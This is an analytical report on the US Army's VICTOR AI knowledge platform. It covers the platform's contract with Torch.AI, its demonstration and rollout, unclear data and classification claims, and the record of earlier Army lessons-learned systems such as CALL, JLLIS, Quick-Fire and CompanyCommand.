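# VICTOR, the US Army's AI platform for doctrine and lessons learned

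## What VICTOR is and what Army knowledge it draws on

VICTOR is a question-answering platform and mobile app that the US Army is building for its soldiers and civilian staff. It combines a discussion forum, a chatbot and links to the Army's existing stores of knowledge. It is meant to let a soldier preparing for an exercise or operation type a question in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from official manuals and other units' experience, instead of searching several websites.

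In August 2026 the Army opened VICTOR to a first group of users. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), officials described them as soldiers and civilian professionals who would test the system and help shape it. The Army aimed to release it to the whole force in the fall. Some headlines suggested that VICTOR was further along. For example, *Army Combined Arms Command Launches VICTOR AI Knowledge Platform* (Camden, 2026) describes a pilot cohort, although its headline announces a launch.

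Later that month Paul Reese, an official at the command that manages VICTOR, told a conference that the platform was still in prototyping. He said the Army was starting that week to load material from about 1,600 databases and intended to begin releasing the tool in October, according to *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026), a report by AFCEA, which organized the conference. If the loading began only then, the first testers probably started with much of the content missing. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public announcement of the wider release.

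### The command behind it

The Combined Arms Command (CAC) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, manages VICTOR. CAC oversees the Army's doctrine, training, education and leader development. It was called the Combined Arms Center until October 2, 2025, and Woode (2025) reported in *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command* that its mission and authorities stayed the same. Much of its work happens in "centers of excellence", each responsible for a branch or function such as aviation. There were 11 of them in six states in September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center Holds Relinquishment of Command Ceremony*.

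Lt. Gen. James P. Isenhower III has led the command since November 18, 2025 (Salters, 2025, *Lt. Gen. Jim P. Isenhower assumes command over the Combined Arms Command*). In July 2026, the president nominated him to the post he already held. The announcement (Department of War, 2026, *Secretary of War General Officer Announcements for July 16, 2026*) used the new name for the job he was nominated to and the old name for his current job, so readers should expect to see both names. Isenhower told staff in December 2025 that the command was growing from 8,000 people to 58,000, and from a budget of $0.8 billion to $4 billion (Siebert, 2025, *CAC CG explains command philosophy at town hall*).

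The Army Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), one level above CAC, is responsible for force generation, training, doctrine, leader development and modernization. A U.S. Army account of its structure lists three major subordinate commands: CAC, the Recruiting Command and the Futures and Concepts Command. Sampson (2026) reported in *LaNeve to industry* that the last of these became the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in October 2026.

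In a change that bears directly on VICTOR, the Army inactivated CAC's Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) in the summer of 2026. CALL had long collected and published observations from the force, and many of its people and functions moved into a new Transformation Integration Directorate under Reese. Interviewed for *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026), he described the result as "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment under one organization". A unit page on DVIDS, the military's media service, is titled *Transformation and Lessons Learned Manager* but describes CALL, which suggests that the title is the successor's name.

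### Manuals and methods

Doctrine is the Army's official guidance on how to operate. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines it as fundamental principles, with the tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols that support them. Doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application."

Writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, part of CAC, and at the centers of excellence produce doctrine, which the Secretary of the Army approves through the Administrative Assistant. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a writing process that has traditionally taken years. The Army's main manual on operations went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, or about one every five years, though the gaps ranged from less than a year to sixteen. By the primer's estimate, the force often needs one to three years after publication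 to fully understand a major change, and up to five for the change to reach everyone.

The manuals come in three tiers. Army doctrine publications state the principles, field manuals describe how the Army carries them out, and Army techniques publications give methods for particular tasks. Where two tiers conflict, the higher one takes precedence. The lowest tier can change fastest because methods become outdated sooner than principles.

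Guidance can also come from outside these tiers. In early October 2026 the Army published "How the Army Fights", and Sampson reported that it is now aligning its weapons purchases, force structure and training with that document. The people loading VICTOR in August would have had to add it later.

Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the methods units use to carry out tasks. Tactics concern how forces arrange themselves in relation to each other, the ground and the enemy. A technique is a method that soldiers may adapt when they do a task. The primer's example is bounding overwatch, in which one group moves while another stays put, ready to cover it with fire. A procedure is a series of steps that soldiers complete the same way every time, such as the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation.

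Soldiers use the abbreviation "TTP" in two ways, which matters for VICTOR because a passage with that label might come from an approved manual or describe one platoon's current habit. In the U.S. Army primer, TTPs belong to doctrine, and a local practice becomes a technique only once the Army has authenticated it. In everyday speech, soldiers use the term for whatever works. Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the VICTOR effort, has talked of soldiers sharing "hard-earned" TTPs with each other, and Reese has talked of sending drone TTPs to soldiers' phones according to where they are stationed. Units work out methods like these themselves, with at most their own commander's approval, and can change them within days, as they may have to. According to Siebert, Isenhower told the same town hall that forces in Ukraine were countering new techniques in about three weeks.

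### What units report

An after action review (AAR) is a unit's structured discussion of what happened in an event and why, often written up afterwards. The unit that took part writes the review and gives its own view, without anyone outside having to agree first. Reviews don't get updated, but new ones keep arriving.

The U.S. Army's *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), which predates the recent reorganization, governs how units submit reviews. It directs most major commands to "encourage" their units to submit a review within 90 days of finishing training or operations. Commanders of brigades (formations of a few thousand soldiers) and smaller units have no standing duty to take part in the lessons process, although headquarters can order reports on particular exercises or deployments. The Army's examples of people VICTOR should help are a squad leader in the motor pool and a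 company commander in the field. Both are well below brigade level, so the units VICTOR is meant to serve have the least obligation to contribute to it.

An observation from training or operations becomes a lesson learned only after someone has checked it and it has changed what units do. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2017) sets out the stages: collect, analyze, validate, record and share. According to Hillner's *Transforming Lessons Learned* (2024), centers of excellence and the offices that develop particular parts of the force deliver the finished lesson.

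Publications based on this work come out far more often than manuals do. A U.S. Army list for 2026 includes at least six items from April and two from June, among them a small-unit leader's guide to new technology and a study of Hamas tactics in Gaza as lessons for defending Taiwan. The regulation requires published material to protect the identities of the people and units involved. This is fair to them and probably makes reporting franker, but it gives readers less information for judging where a lesson came from.

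### Papers, courses and posts

Reese also listed professional papers among the material going into VICTOR. Individual soldiers and other specialists write these, and journal editors decide what to print. Many appear on the website Line of Departure. According to the U.S. Army's *New Line of Departure app*, the site has brought together the journals of the Army's branches since October 2024 and drew more than 50,000 views in April 2026. Publication doesn't make a paper's advice Army policy, and some of the most useful papers will be ones whose writers disagree with that policy.

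Programs of instruction are the plans from which Army schools teach their courses. A soldier who has passed a course will reasonably take its content as the approved way of doing things. The programs tend to lag behind doctrine because schools have to revise them after a manual changes. Public descriptions of VICTOR don't cover who will approve the course material that goes into it or how staff will remove superseded versions.

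VICTOR also draws on forum posts. NDTV's *US Army Tests AI Chatbot To Guide Soldiers On Battlefield Decisions*, which summarizes an April 2026 WIRED report, describes a chatbot named VictorBot that answers questions and links to relevant insights from other service members. A post can go up in minutes and may describe something its author learned that morning. The public accounts don't mention an approval step before others can read it.

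### When a post contradicts a manual

Suppose a sergeant writes on the forum that his platoon no longer does something the way the manual describes. This example is invented, but the forum is meant to attract posts like it. How a reader should interpret the post depends on which part of the manual the platoon has stopped following.

If he recommends leaving two lines out of the medical evacuation request to save time, the manual should take precedence. The request is a procedure, and the people receiving it need to find the same information in the same place every time. If he instead writes that the usual form of bounding overwatch leaves his soldiers exposed to drones, and that they now move in smaller groups, he is describing a technique, which leaders are already expected to adjust under the manual. He may be generalizing from one bad experience, but he may well be right, years before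 the next edition comes out. The U.S. Army primer acknowledges that changes in doctrine often begin as local best practices.

The rule about higher and lower tiers doesn't help here because it ranks only manuals, not forum posts. A soldier asking VICTOR about the subject would need to see both passages and know that one is approved and the other is a colleague's report. The Army promises "synthesized answers" drawn from many repositories. If VICTOR merged the manual and the post without distinguishing them, the soldier would lose the information needed to choose between them. It is not publicly known whether VICTOR does this.

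Official documents can also mislead if they are old. When doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth used a different AI tool, it produced a test question from an outdated manual. Stenson reported that the person making the test noticed the mistake only because they were an expert on the topic. Many of VICTOR's users will be asking because they lack that expertise, so they could miss a similar mistake.

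These contradictions could also lead to changes in doctrine. According to AFCEA, Reese told the conference that VICTOR would flag when a significant share of the force was not following doctrine, which might prompt the Army to change the manual. This could speed up a very slow revision process, but it needs care because a widespread practice can be a bad habit. The primer mentions "what 51 percent of the force does" as a casual description of doctrine, but its own definition depends on approval.

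The Army's plans for the app are in tension with its account of doctrine. Nielsen promises "instant, customized answers," but the primer says doctrine "is not a catalogue of answers to specific problems" and that its value lies in teaching people how to think about those problems. An instant answer suits a question about a message format, but the primer implies that a soldier should treat an answer about tactics as a starting point.

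### Three terms from AI

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It produces an answer by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The most likely words do not always form a true statement, so a model can write something fluent and confident but false, which specialists call hallucination.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data, such as a collection of Army manuals. This changes the model's internal numbers and spreads the content across them, so nobody can simply take out one page when a manual changes.

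Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the documents outside the model. When a user asks a question, software finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The answer can then cite its sources, and staff can replace an old manual without retraining the model.

Accounts of VICTOR don't clearly distinguish these methods. NDTV described the system as "trained" on data from real missions, which taken literally would mean something like fine-tuning. But NDTV also said the chatbot links to other soldiers' contributions, and the U.S. Army statement says VICTOR connects existing repositories without replacing them. Both sound more like retrieval, though a system can use both methods. The choice matters for the sergeant's post because retrieval lets the builders label each passage, for example as "field manual" or "forum post", and show that label to the soldier. A model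 that has only learned the text in training can't reliably show which of its words came from the manual and which from the sergeant.

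## What official statements, the contract and the press demonstration establish

Nearly all the public information about VICTOR comes from a few contract records, one demonstration to a magazine, one Army statement and one conference talk, all from 2026. The contract records are the most precise, but they cover money and dates and contain little about the software. The rest comes from officials who are responsible for VICTOR or want it to succeed, and they mostly described what they hoped it would do.

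### The contract

Torch Research LLC, a small business in Leawood, Kansas, won the VICTOR contract on January 30, 2026. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026) reprints the Pentagon's early February contract list, which includes the award. The contract is worth up to $43,930,459 and could run until January 29, 2031, and the work takes place at Fort Leavenworth. HigherGov (2026), a commercial database of government contracts, lists the company as Torch.AI.

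The Army has not committed to spending all of that money. It set aside $11,972,629 when it awarded the contract, and HigherGov lists the current term as one year, ending on January 29, 2027. The remaining $31,957,830 appears to depend on the Army extending the contract. Over four more years, that would be about $8 million a year, a third less than in the first year. The higher first-year price might cover setting up the system, although the public records don't break it down. As of early December 2026, the Army probably has only weeks left to decide whether to pay for a second year.

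The contract has a fixed price, so Torch.AI bears any cost overruns. HigherGov also lists it as performance-based, a federal term for contracts that specify the results a supplier must achieve rather than how it does the work. Such contracts normally include measurable standards, so Torch.AI may have targets to meet. The Army hasn't published any, and they could cover the service's availability rather than the accuracy of its answers.

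The Army seems to have bought a product that already existed in some form. HigherGov describes the purchase as "software as a service", meaning the supplier runs the software and the customer pays to use it, and categorizes it as "commercially available". (The Pentagon's list has "Software as a Solution", which looks like a mistake.) The money came from the Army's operation and maintenance budget, which mainly covers running costs. In a caption to its August statement, the Army described VICTOR as "being configured" by CAC, which suits an existing product better than a new one. But HigherGov files the contract under the industry code for custom programming, so Torch.AI is probably also writing some new software.

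Any company could compete for the contract, but only Torch.AI bid, so the Army had no other proposal to compare. Single bids aren't unusual; on the same list, the Pentagon reported them for an $81.9 million Army contract for engineering and technical help and a $67.5 million Army contract with Lockheed Martin.

It is also hard to judge how demanding the Army's requirements were. The VICTOR award notice has no description on BidPulsar, a site that copies federal contract notices, and HigherGov has only a short title. The title begins with "CSO", which probably stands for "commercial solutions opening", a procedure in which companies propose their own answers to a problem an agency has outlined. If so, the Army may never have written a detailed specification.

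### The April demonstration

In April, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, showed a prototype of VICTOR to the magazine WIRED. WIRED's article came out on April 8, according to a notice from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where one of the article's outside experts works. The notice, *The US Army Is Building Its Own Chatbot for Combat* (2026), has the same title as the article. Much of what other outlets have since published about VICTOR summarizes that article, and the summaries don't always agree.

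IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* is the most detailed press account. It reports that Miller gave the example of a soldier who needs to configure electromagnetic warfare systems for a mission. Units use these systems to detect and jam an enemy's radio and radar signals, among other things. Instead of tracking down the right specialist or searching separate manuals, the soldier can ask VictorBot, which writes an answer and cites the forum threads it came from.

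It was a sensible example, because few soldiers know the subject well and those who do may be in another unit. Miller called it "such a hard topic" and said that VICTOR could answer and "cite all of the lessons learned" from different units. Confirming that it cites all of them would require searching the Army's records on the subject for any the chatbot had missed, and none of the accounts describes such a check.

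The demonstration establishes that a working prototype existed about ten weeks after the contract award, and that citing sources was part of the design early on. Miller presented the citations as a way to reduce errors, since they tie each answer to Army records that a soldier can look up. But an official who picks the question can pick one the system handles well, and a single example can't show how often VictorBot would be right about other subjects or what it does when the records contain no answer.

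Nielsen, the VICTOR lead, told WIRED in April that the Army wanted the platform because brigades were repeating the same tactical mistakes on different deployments. What they learned stayed inside the unit, he said. He also said that soldiers would eventually be able to upload images and video for the system to analyze. Neither the Army's August statement nor AFCEA's report on the conference mentions this plan.

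Nielsen added that VICTOR would be "one of the only sources with access to authoritative Army information." It is not clear what he meant. VICTOR's access to doctrine is not unique, since the AI tool that Fort Leavenworth's doctrine writers tried also drew on Army manuals. Nielsen may have meant that VICTOR combines manuals with reports from units, which would be more unusual.

### The company Miller would not name

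Miller told WIRED that an outside company was working with the Army to run and fine-tune the AI models behind VICTOR. According to IBTimes UK, he declined to name the company because the Army had not yet announced the contract. But the Pentagon had publicly listed the award two months earlier. The Army had also named Torch.AI as the winner in a separate notice posted on February 26, which HigherGov's *Victor* (2026) reproduces.

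Miller may not have known about these notices, or he may have been waiting for a press release. He could also have meant a different company, such as a subcontractor that supplies or hosts the models. HigherGov lists no subcontracts, which is slight evidence against a subcontractor, but its contract record was last modified in February and the Army did not require a subcontracting plan. Torch.AI seems more likely to be the company he meant, because a company that sells software as a service would normally run it.

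Miller spoke of fine-tuning, so the Army and its vendor are more likely to have built VICTOR around one or more existing models than to have trained a new one. Several outlets' reports that the Army was building its own chatbot, including Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), could be taken to mean that it was training a large language model from scratch, as OpenAI or Google does.

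VICTOR may use both retrieval and fine-tuning, if Miller's account is accurate. The prototype cited its sources, which suggests retrieval, and Miller said the vendor was fine-tuning models. He apparently didn't say what training material the vendor was using. It could be Army manuals and reports, or examples that teach a model to write in a certain format and cite its sources. The latter would put much less Army knowledge into the model itself.

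### Testers in August and release in October

By August the Army was willing to let other people try a version of VICTOR. Its August 5 statement called the first users "an initial group of innovators", but officials didn't give the group's size, its members' units or the length of the trial. They said the version for the whole force would come with "multiple user upgrades" but didn't specify them.

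Later that month, Reese told the TechNet Augusta conference that the testers came from "across the operational force" and from the centers of excellence, and that they were "working through some of the user experience", AFCEA reported. Testing of this kind shows whether people can navigate the app and want to use it again. Staff at the centers of excellence know their subjects well, so they may also have caught wrong answers. But a proper test of accuracy would need experts to check a large set of answers against the sources, and officials haven't mentioned such a test.

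The Army's statement gave "this fall" as the target for releasing VICTOR, and Reese's talk gave October as the target for beginning the release. The two are compatible if the Army meant to give VICTOR to a few units at a time. October has passed, but fall doesn't end until December 21.

As of December 6, 2026, there appears to be no public report of that release, and the Army seems not to have published any user numbers or evaluation of the system. A delay or a limited release seems more likely than a full release that nobody reported, because the Army issued a statement when the first testers got the app and would probably have wanted to publicize a bigger step. It could still have released VICTOR without announcing it, since an app for soldiers doesn't need outside publicity.

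### 500 repositories or 1,600 databases

The April and August accounts are hard to reconcile on how much material VICTOR contained. In April, IBTimes UK reported that the data pool behind the prototype "already spans more than 500 repositories". Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* similarly describes a system that "pulls from" more than 500. But by Reese's account, the Army was only starting to load its roughly 1,600 databases in August.

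The April figure may have counted the sources the Army had found, not the ones it had loaded. Reese spoke of "databases that we have identified" and then said that loading was starting that week, which lends this reading some support. The total could have grown from 500 to 1,600 as staff kept looking. But the prototype must have contained some material by April, because Miller showed it answering a question with citations.

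The Army might also have loaded 500 repositories into the prototype and then started again for the version it meant to release. Teams often build a prototype on a temporary copy of the data. A restart would explain why Reese talked about starting. But he said in the same talk that VICTOR was still a prototype, and none of the sources mentions a second version.

It is less likely that the Army was adding another 1,100 sources to the first 500. Reese said the material still to be loaded included doctrine and after action reviews, which the Army would presumably have loaded first because they are the most obvious things for VICTOR to contain.

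The two numbers may measure different things. Nobody has explained publicly what counts as a repository or a database, and one repository could hold several databases. Without those definitions, readers also can't tell much from either figure about the amount of useful content. A database could be a large archive or a folder with a few reports from a single exercise.

Reese's account deserves more weight than the April figure. AFCEA quoted him directly, and his directorate handles the observations that VICTOR will draw on, whereas the April figure comes from other outlets' paraphrases of an interview. Most plausibly, the prototype ran on a smaller or temporary collection and the main loading began in August, though no official has confirmed this.

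If so, the schedule was tight, because the Army would have had to load about 130 to 180 databases a week to finish all 1,600 by the end of October. Software can copy files at that pace, but people would have struggled to check that the material was current, that it wasn't duplicated and that every user had permission to see it. The Army may have planned to start the release with only part of the material. That would be reasonable, provided that VICTOR warned soldiers when it had no sources on a subject.

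### Whether VICTOR uses classified data

IBTimes UK reported that the Army was training VictorBot on "classified data from active combat operations in Ukraine and Iran", but the article doesn't quote an official saying so. In the remarks it quotes, Miller and Nielsen talk about lessons learned and "authoritative Army information", and neither mentions classification. If the claim is true, it would limit who could use the system and where.

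Other outlets that summarized the WIRED article used different wording. Semafor wrote of "internal information" from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran, and Homeland Security Today wrote of "lessons" from the war in Ukraine and the American campaign against Iran. The Army keeps a great deal of information internal without classifying it. Much of this is "controlled unclassified information", which the government has to protect even though its release would not damage national security the way a leak of classified material could.

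The IBTimes UK article's claim about classified data isn't strong evidence, because the article is unreliable on other points too. Its headline calls VictorBot the Army's first AI chatbot for troops, but the Army first deployed another one, CamoGPT, in the spring of 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. The article also describes VICTOR as a tool the Army would build and control "entirely in-house", then reports that an outside vendor was running the models.

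The Army's plans for VICTOR also make it poorly suited to classified material. Officials describe a "mobile-first" app for the whole force, and Reese said soldiers would use their cellphones to set up a profile that selects the lessons relevant to them. Soldiers can normally open classified files only on approved equipment and networks, and ordinary phones are not approved. The Army could run a separate version on a classified network or remove sensitive details from reports before loading them, but no official has publicly described either arrangement.

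The public record doesn't support the claim that VICTOR contains classified data, but it doesn't rule it out either. The Army calls the platform "secure" without stating the highest classification of information it can hold. That level will affect how useful VICTOR is, because some of the most valuable reports from Iran and Ukraine are probably classified. Leaving them out would create gaps on the subjects soldiers most want to ask about, but including them would prevent many of those soldiers from using the platform.

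The military sometimes discloses what kinds of information its staff can use with an AI tool. When the Pentagon made a version of OpenAI's chatbot available on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff, on August 31, 2026, it was public from the first day that staff could use the chatbot for work involving controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

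### Other facts the Army has not disclosed

The Army has not named the language model or models that VICTOR uses. Torch.AI holds the contract, but companies often build their products on models that others have developed. Without a name, outsiders can't look up how the model has performed in published tests or what weaknesses researchers have found in it. The contract could last until 2031, and better models now appear every few months, so Torch.AI will probably replace the model at least once. A test of VICTOR in 2026 might then reveal little about the system soldiers are using in 2028.

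Officials haven't said where the models run, or whether VICTOR works without a network connection. This matters for one of the Army's examples, the company commander in the field, who may have a weak signal or have ordered everyone to switch off their devices so the enemy can't locate them. Reese told the conference that a "mesh network" would allow the Army to share information quickly. In the technical sense, a mesh network passes data from device to device and can keep working when a central connection fails. But Reese was talking about breaking down barriers between organizations and may have meant the term figuratively.

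VICTOR has no public accuracy targets. The closest the August statement comes to a condition for release is that testers' feedback should leave the platform "fully tuned to warfighter needs", which nobody could measure. A usable target would specify how often answers must be correct, how often a citation must support its sentence, and perhaps how often the chatbot should report that it has found nothing. It would also need to count some mistakes as worse than others, since a wrong jammer setting could do more harm than a wrong publication date. The Army may have such targets in the contract or in internal plans, and it will need some basis for deciding whether to extend the contract in January.

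The Army has not published any test results either. It has not said how many people tested VICTOR, how many questions they asked, or what share of the answers they found wrong or useless. Some of this could be sensitive, since an enemy might learn something from a list of the questions soldiers ask or a description of the prompts that make the chatbot fail. It is harder to see what an enemy could do with the number of users or an overall error rate. The Army's article on CamoGPT, another of its systems, gave a figure of 75,000 users, though that doesn't show how many use it regularly or whether they get good answers.

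## What earlier Army lessons-learned systems achieved

The case for VICTOR is that Army units repeat other units' mistakes because the lessons are scattered and hard to find. In its August 2026 statement, the U.S. Army called this "a long-standing problem" and blamed "disconnected data silos". Four decades of audits and studies strongly support the claim that units repeat mistakes, but only partly support the explanation. Auditors found poor search tools and scattered records, but they also found units repeating mistakes that the Army had already identified and publicized.

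### Forty years of collecting

By the mid-1980s the Army had spent heavily on the National Training Center, a desert site in California where units fight mock battles, but it had no method for capturing what they learned there. The 1983 invasion of Grenada showed that it had no system for combat lessons either, according to *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System*, by the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL). The U.S. Army's *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 25 years* reports that Wesley Clark, then a colonel, proposed a program to cover both. The Army's chief of staff set up CALL on August 1, 1985, and it first collected combat lessons during the 1989 invasion of Panama (U.S. Army, 2015).

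In the mid-1990s, CALL had only about 25 analysts, who gathered observations, looked for trends and published them in bulletins and newsletters. It opened a public website in 1994. Around its 25th anniversary, it was planning a new portal that one official hoped would "almost eliminate" response time.

In the U.S. Army's *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 30 years of service* (2015), CALL's director, Col. Paul Reese, called it the one directorate "completely dedicated" to making sure the Army didn't repeat its mistakes. He is apparently the same Paul Reese who now runs the directorate that absorbed much of CALL. Part of the Army's case for VICTOR in 2026 is that the Army still repeats its mistakes.

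### From an observation to a changed practice

The U.S. Army's lessons-learned regulation, AR 11-33, distinguishes between recording a lesson and learning it. For example, CALL reported in March 1994 that units were routinely deploying without enough material to secure their equipment during shipping. Under the 2022 version of the regulation, a report like that would go through several stages.

Someone who saw the problem writes it down as an observation. A reviewer then checks that it is accurate, relevant and potentially useful. If it passes, it becomes a "lesson", which is either a best practice for others to copy or an "issue" that someone has to fix, like the shipping problem. If at least three validated observations from several sources support the same lesson within a reasonable period, the Army calls it a trend.

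Under the regulation, a recorded lesson counts as learned only once it has led to an "internalized change". Issues that a unit can't fix itself can go to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, where a working group of staff officers, a council of colonels and a committee of generals look for a solution. For the shipping problem, they might change a supply allowance or a course. The Army staff's operations office then monitors whether the change happens.

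Before this process is finished, an officer preparing to ship vehicles could use a search tool to find the observation and pack more straps, even if no committee had discussed it. But the next officer would have to think to ask the same question, whereas a larger supply allowance would also help units that never asked.

The Army's own checks on the process focus on recording. Organizations required to run a lessons program must evaluate it at least once every five years, using a list of questions in the regulation. The questions cover whether the organization has appointed and trained a lessons manager, written a policy, and reviewed and shared its observations, but not whether it has resolved any issues.

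In June 2017 the U.S. Army stated that all of its organizations took part in the program. In 2018 it exempted brigades and smaller units as part of an effort to focus on readiness.

### Mistakes the Army already knew about

The best independent evidence is *Army Training* (1993), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors found that units were repeating many of the same mistakes at the Army's training centers even though CALL was identifying and sharing the lessons. Some of the mistakes could have killed people in a real battle. When fighting began in the Persian Gulf in 1991, Army officials tried to fix training problems that could lead soldiers to fire on their own side. The Army had identified most of those problems two years earlier and had not corrected them.

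The officials responsible for training already had the information, so difficulty finding lessons can't explain that delay. GAO blamed the lack of any procedure for deciding which lessons mattered most or for tracking what Army schools did with them. Nobody held the schools accountable for solving the problems.

GAO's *Military Training* (1995) examined lessons-learned programs in all the services. Over a year, GAO staff read regulations and lessons databases and interviewed program managers, training center officials and the leaders of selected units. The findings on the Army relied mainly on the 1993 audit, with limited follow-up at CALL. GAO judged that Army lessons were widely distributed and "readily available" to units. But many of the problems in a 1992 Army report were still occurring, including poorly coordinated gunfire, unfocused reconnaissance and badly planned communications.

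In 1995, however, lessons were "readily available" in the sense that CALL sent its findings out in bulletins and newsletters, so a commander might have had to remember a paragraph he had read months before. GAO's finding shows that distributing lessons wasn't enough, but commanders may also have had trouble finding the right lesson when they needed it, and VICTOR could still help with that.

The same audit describes the clearest success in this record. The Army counted and analyzed friendly-fire incidents at the National Training Center from 1990 to 1993, identified the pattern, treated the incidents as a priority and put a plan into effect to correct it. These steps went further than making reports easier to find. Incidents there then fell by more than half. The plan's own effect is uncertain because GAO gave two different starting points for the decline, 1990 and the start of the plan,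 and had no comparison group.

### The joint system

The armed forces also tried to bring their lessons together in one place. GAO had recommended a universally available database as early as 1979, but by the 2000s the Defense Department had more than 30 separate lessons systems, according to *Lessons about Lessons*, Thomas and Schultz's (2015) history of the joint program. They write that the Joint Staff chose a Marine Corps system as the basis for a single replacement. The replacement, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), went into service in January 2008.

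After September 11, 2001, the Secretary of Defense asked what American forces had learned from combating terrorism in the preceding years. Staff searched the joint lessons-learned database of the time, then had to request more information from across the force. Their answer took about three months and, as Thomas and Schultz report, was not considered adequate. Better search would probably have made this faster, but the extra request suggests that the database lacked much of what the staff needed.

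By 2014 JLLIS had more than 111,000 active users and over 295,000 observations, but it was very hard to search. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) looked at lessons about hiring contractors to support military operations (operational contract support, or OCS). GAO's auditors interviewed officials from the four services and six regional commands and watched a demonstration of JLLIS.

JLLIS accepted only one search word at a time, so "operational contract support" was an invalid search. The abbreviation "OCS" returned 2,191 results, some about officer candidate school. The system had no label for the subject that would have narrowed the list. Officials at three of the six commands told GAO they had trouble finding lessons on operational contract support. Experienced users such as doctrine writers could find what they wanted, but occasional users struggled.

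This is the best evidence for the Army's explanation. Software that can interpret a question would probably distinguish a contract from a school for officers, and an occasional user wouldn't need to learn how the database worked. The commands also kept lessons on local SharePoint sites, some behind firewalls. If VICTOR can connect sites like these, people could find useful material they don't know exists.

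GAO also found problems that better search would not have fixed. U.S. Pacific Command recorded that it needed a single headquarters to manage contracts during operations and issued instructions for setting one up. It never added that solution to JLLIS, so another command searching for the same problem would have found only the problem. An official at U.S. European Command said the command's review could take a year or more before an issue went into the system. U.S. Central Command officials relied entirely on personal relationships, emails and phone calls to share these lessons.

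By late 2015 the Joint Staff had created a shared page for the subject, and it later introduced a standard title format that worked as a label. GAO closed all its recommendations as implemented, which shows that the military added the features but not that more people found or used the lessons. Sharing on other subjects remained poor. Citing another GAO audit, Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018) reported that the services flying the F-35 fighter still seemed to keep their lessons in separate systems.

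### Quick-Fire

The Army had tried using AI to answer questions from its lessons before VICTOR. CALL ran a tool called Quick-Fire, which tracked observations from a unit's submission to the finished lesson. CALL first kept the data in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage and sharing software, then moved it to Vantage, the Army's data platform.

By the spring of 2025, Quick-Fire could use generative AI to answer questions in ordinary language, drawing on observations, doctrine and outside documents. It could link its citations to those documents, search video, and draft summaries and after action reports. Its dashboard drew on CALL's entire archive of publications. The Army now promises much of this from VICTOR, whose first testers got access more than a year later.

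Quick-Fire's main gaps were in field use and content. Its mobile functions were offline, and users had to upload field data by hand. CALL planned to add after action reviews, observers' reports and video from the combat training centers in early 2026, along with a mobile app. Later that year Quick-Fire was to become the lessons-learned part of HAVOC, a wider set of data tools that CAC was building.

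Officials haven't explained publicly whether these plans went ahead, or whether VICTOR replaces Quick-Fire, uses it or searches the same material. Hillner's account doesn't report how many soldiers used Quick-Fire or whether any unit changed what it did. In April 2026 Nielsen was still describing brigades that repeated each other's mistakes. This is weak evidence against AI search, since soldiers in those brigades may never have heard of Quick-Fire or had a convenient way to use it. Quick-Fire's usage records could give the Army better evidence by showing which questions soldiers asked, whether they opened the cited documents and whether they used it again.

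### CompanyCommand and what drew people to it

VICTOR's forum has a different predecessor, CompanyCommand, a network for officers in charge of companies, which are units of about 150 soldiers. *CompanyCommand* (Dixon, 2013) traces the network's grassroots beginnings to 1995. Two officers, Nate Allen and Tony Burgess, built it up, and commanders were using it online by 2000. Members talked on the site, in mess halls, and over the hoods of vehicles in Iraq.

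In May 2009, CompanyCommand.com had 18,000 members and 60,000 page views a month, but its team warned that budget cuts might close it. A colonel had asked the team, "What does a website have to do with the mission?" The team asked members for stories about how the forum had helped, and several replied in the comments on Small Wars Journal's *Goodbye CompanyCommand.com?* (2009).

Most of them described access to people. A new commander could question someone who had recently done the same job in another brigade, and former commanders who had since become colonels sometimes joined in. One officer valued talking freely with experienced colleagues, "FOR FREE and not on any evaluation." Others took documents and reading lists from the site, and one believed some of his soldiers were alive because of what he had learned there.

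The comments are sincere, but they come from people trying to save a forum they liked, so they can't show how useful it was to an average member. The page views also come to only about three per member per month. The comments are still good evidence of what the most committed users wanted, including friendships with other commanders. A chatbot could find the document or summarize the old discussion, but it couldn't provide those friendships.

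West Point's Center for Junior Officers is the successor to CompanyCommand's team. A later forum, Junior Officer, limited access to current, future and some former officers of the same ranks. Brock, who helped to launch it, wrote that the restriction made the discussion more honest. Members could also use the forum on a phone without inserting a military identity card.

### The Army's own forums

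The Army responded to CompanyCommand's success with the Battle Command Knowledge System (BCKS), a program that included official forums. Each forum had a topic and a facilitator, as the program's director explained in *Soldiers’ Online Chats Produce Valuable Army Knowledge, Colonel Says* (2008).

S3-XO.net, a forum that became part of BCKS, shows how fragile these forums could be. It served operations officers and executive officers, who run much of the daily work of battalions and brigades. For *Assessing Army Professional Forums* (2006), Cianciolo, Heiden and Prevou examined its plans, posts and membership and interviewed about 40 people, including users and facilitators of other forums.

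Students at the Army's staff college launched the forum in May 2003. Within months they graduated and moved to new posts, and activity dropped. The professor who had helped them went to Afghanistan for a year. As the forum was recovering in 2004, the Army shut it for about two months over security concerns, then reopened it with new login requirements. Activity was slow to pick up again, and the forum's leaders relaunched it that December.

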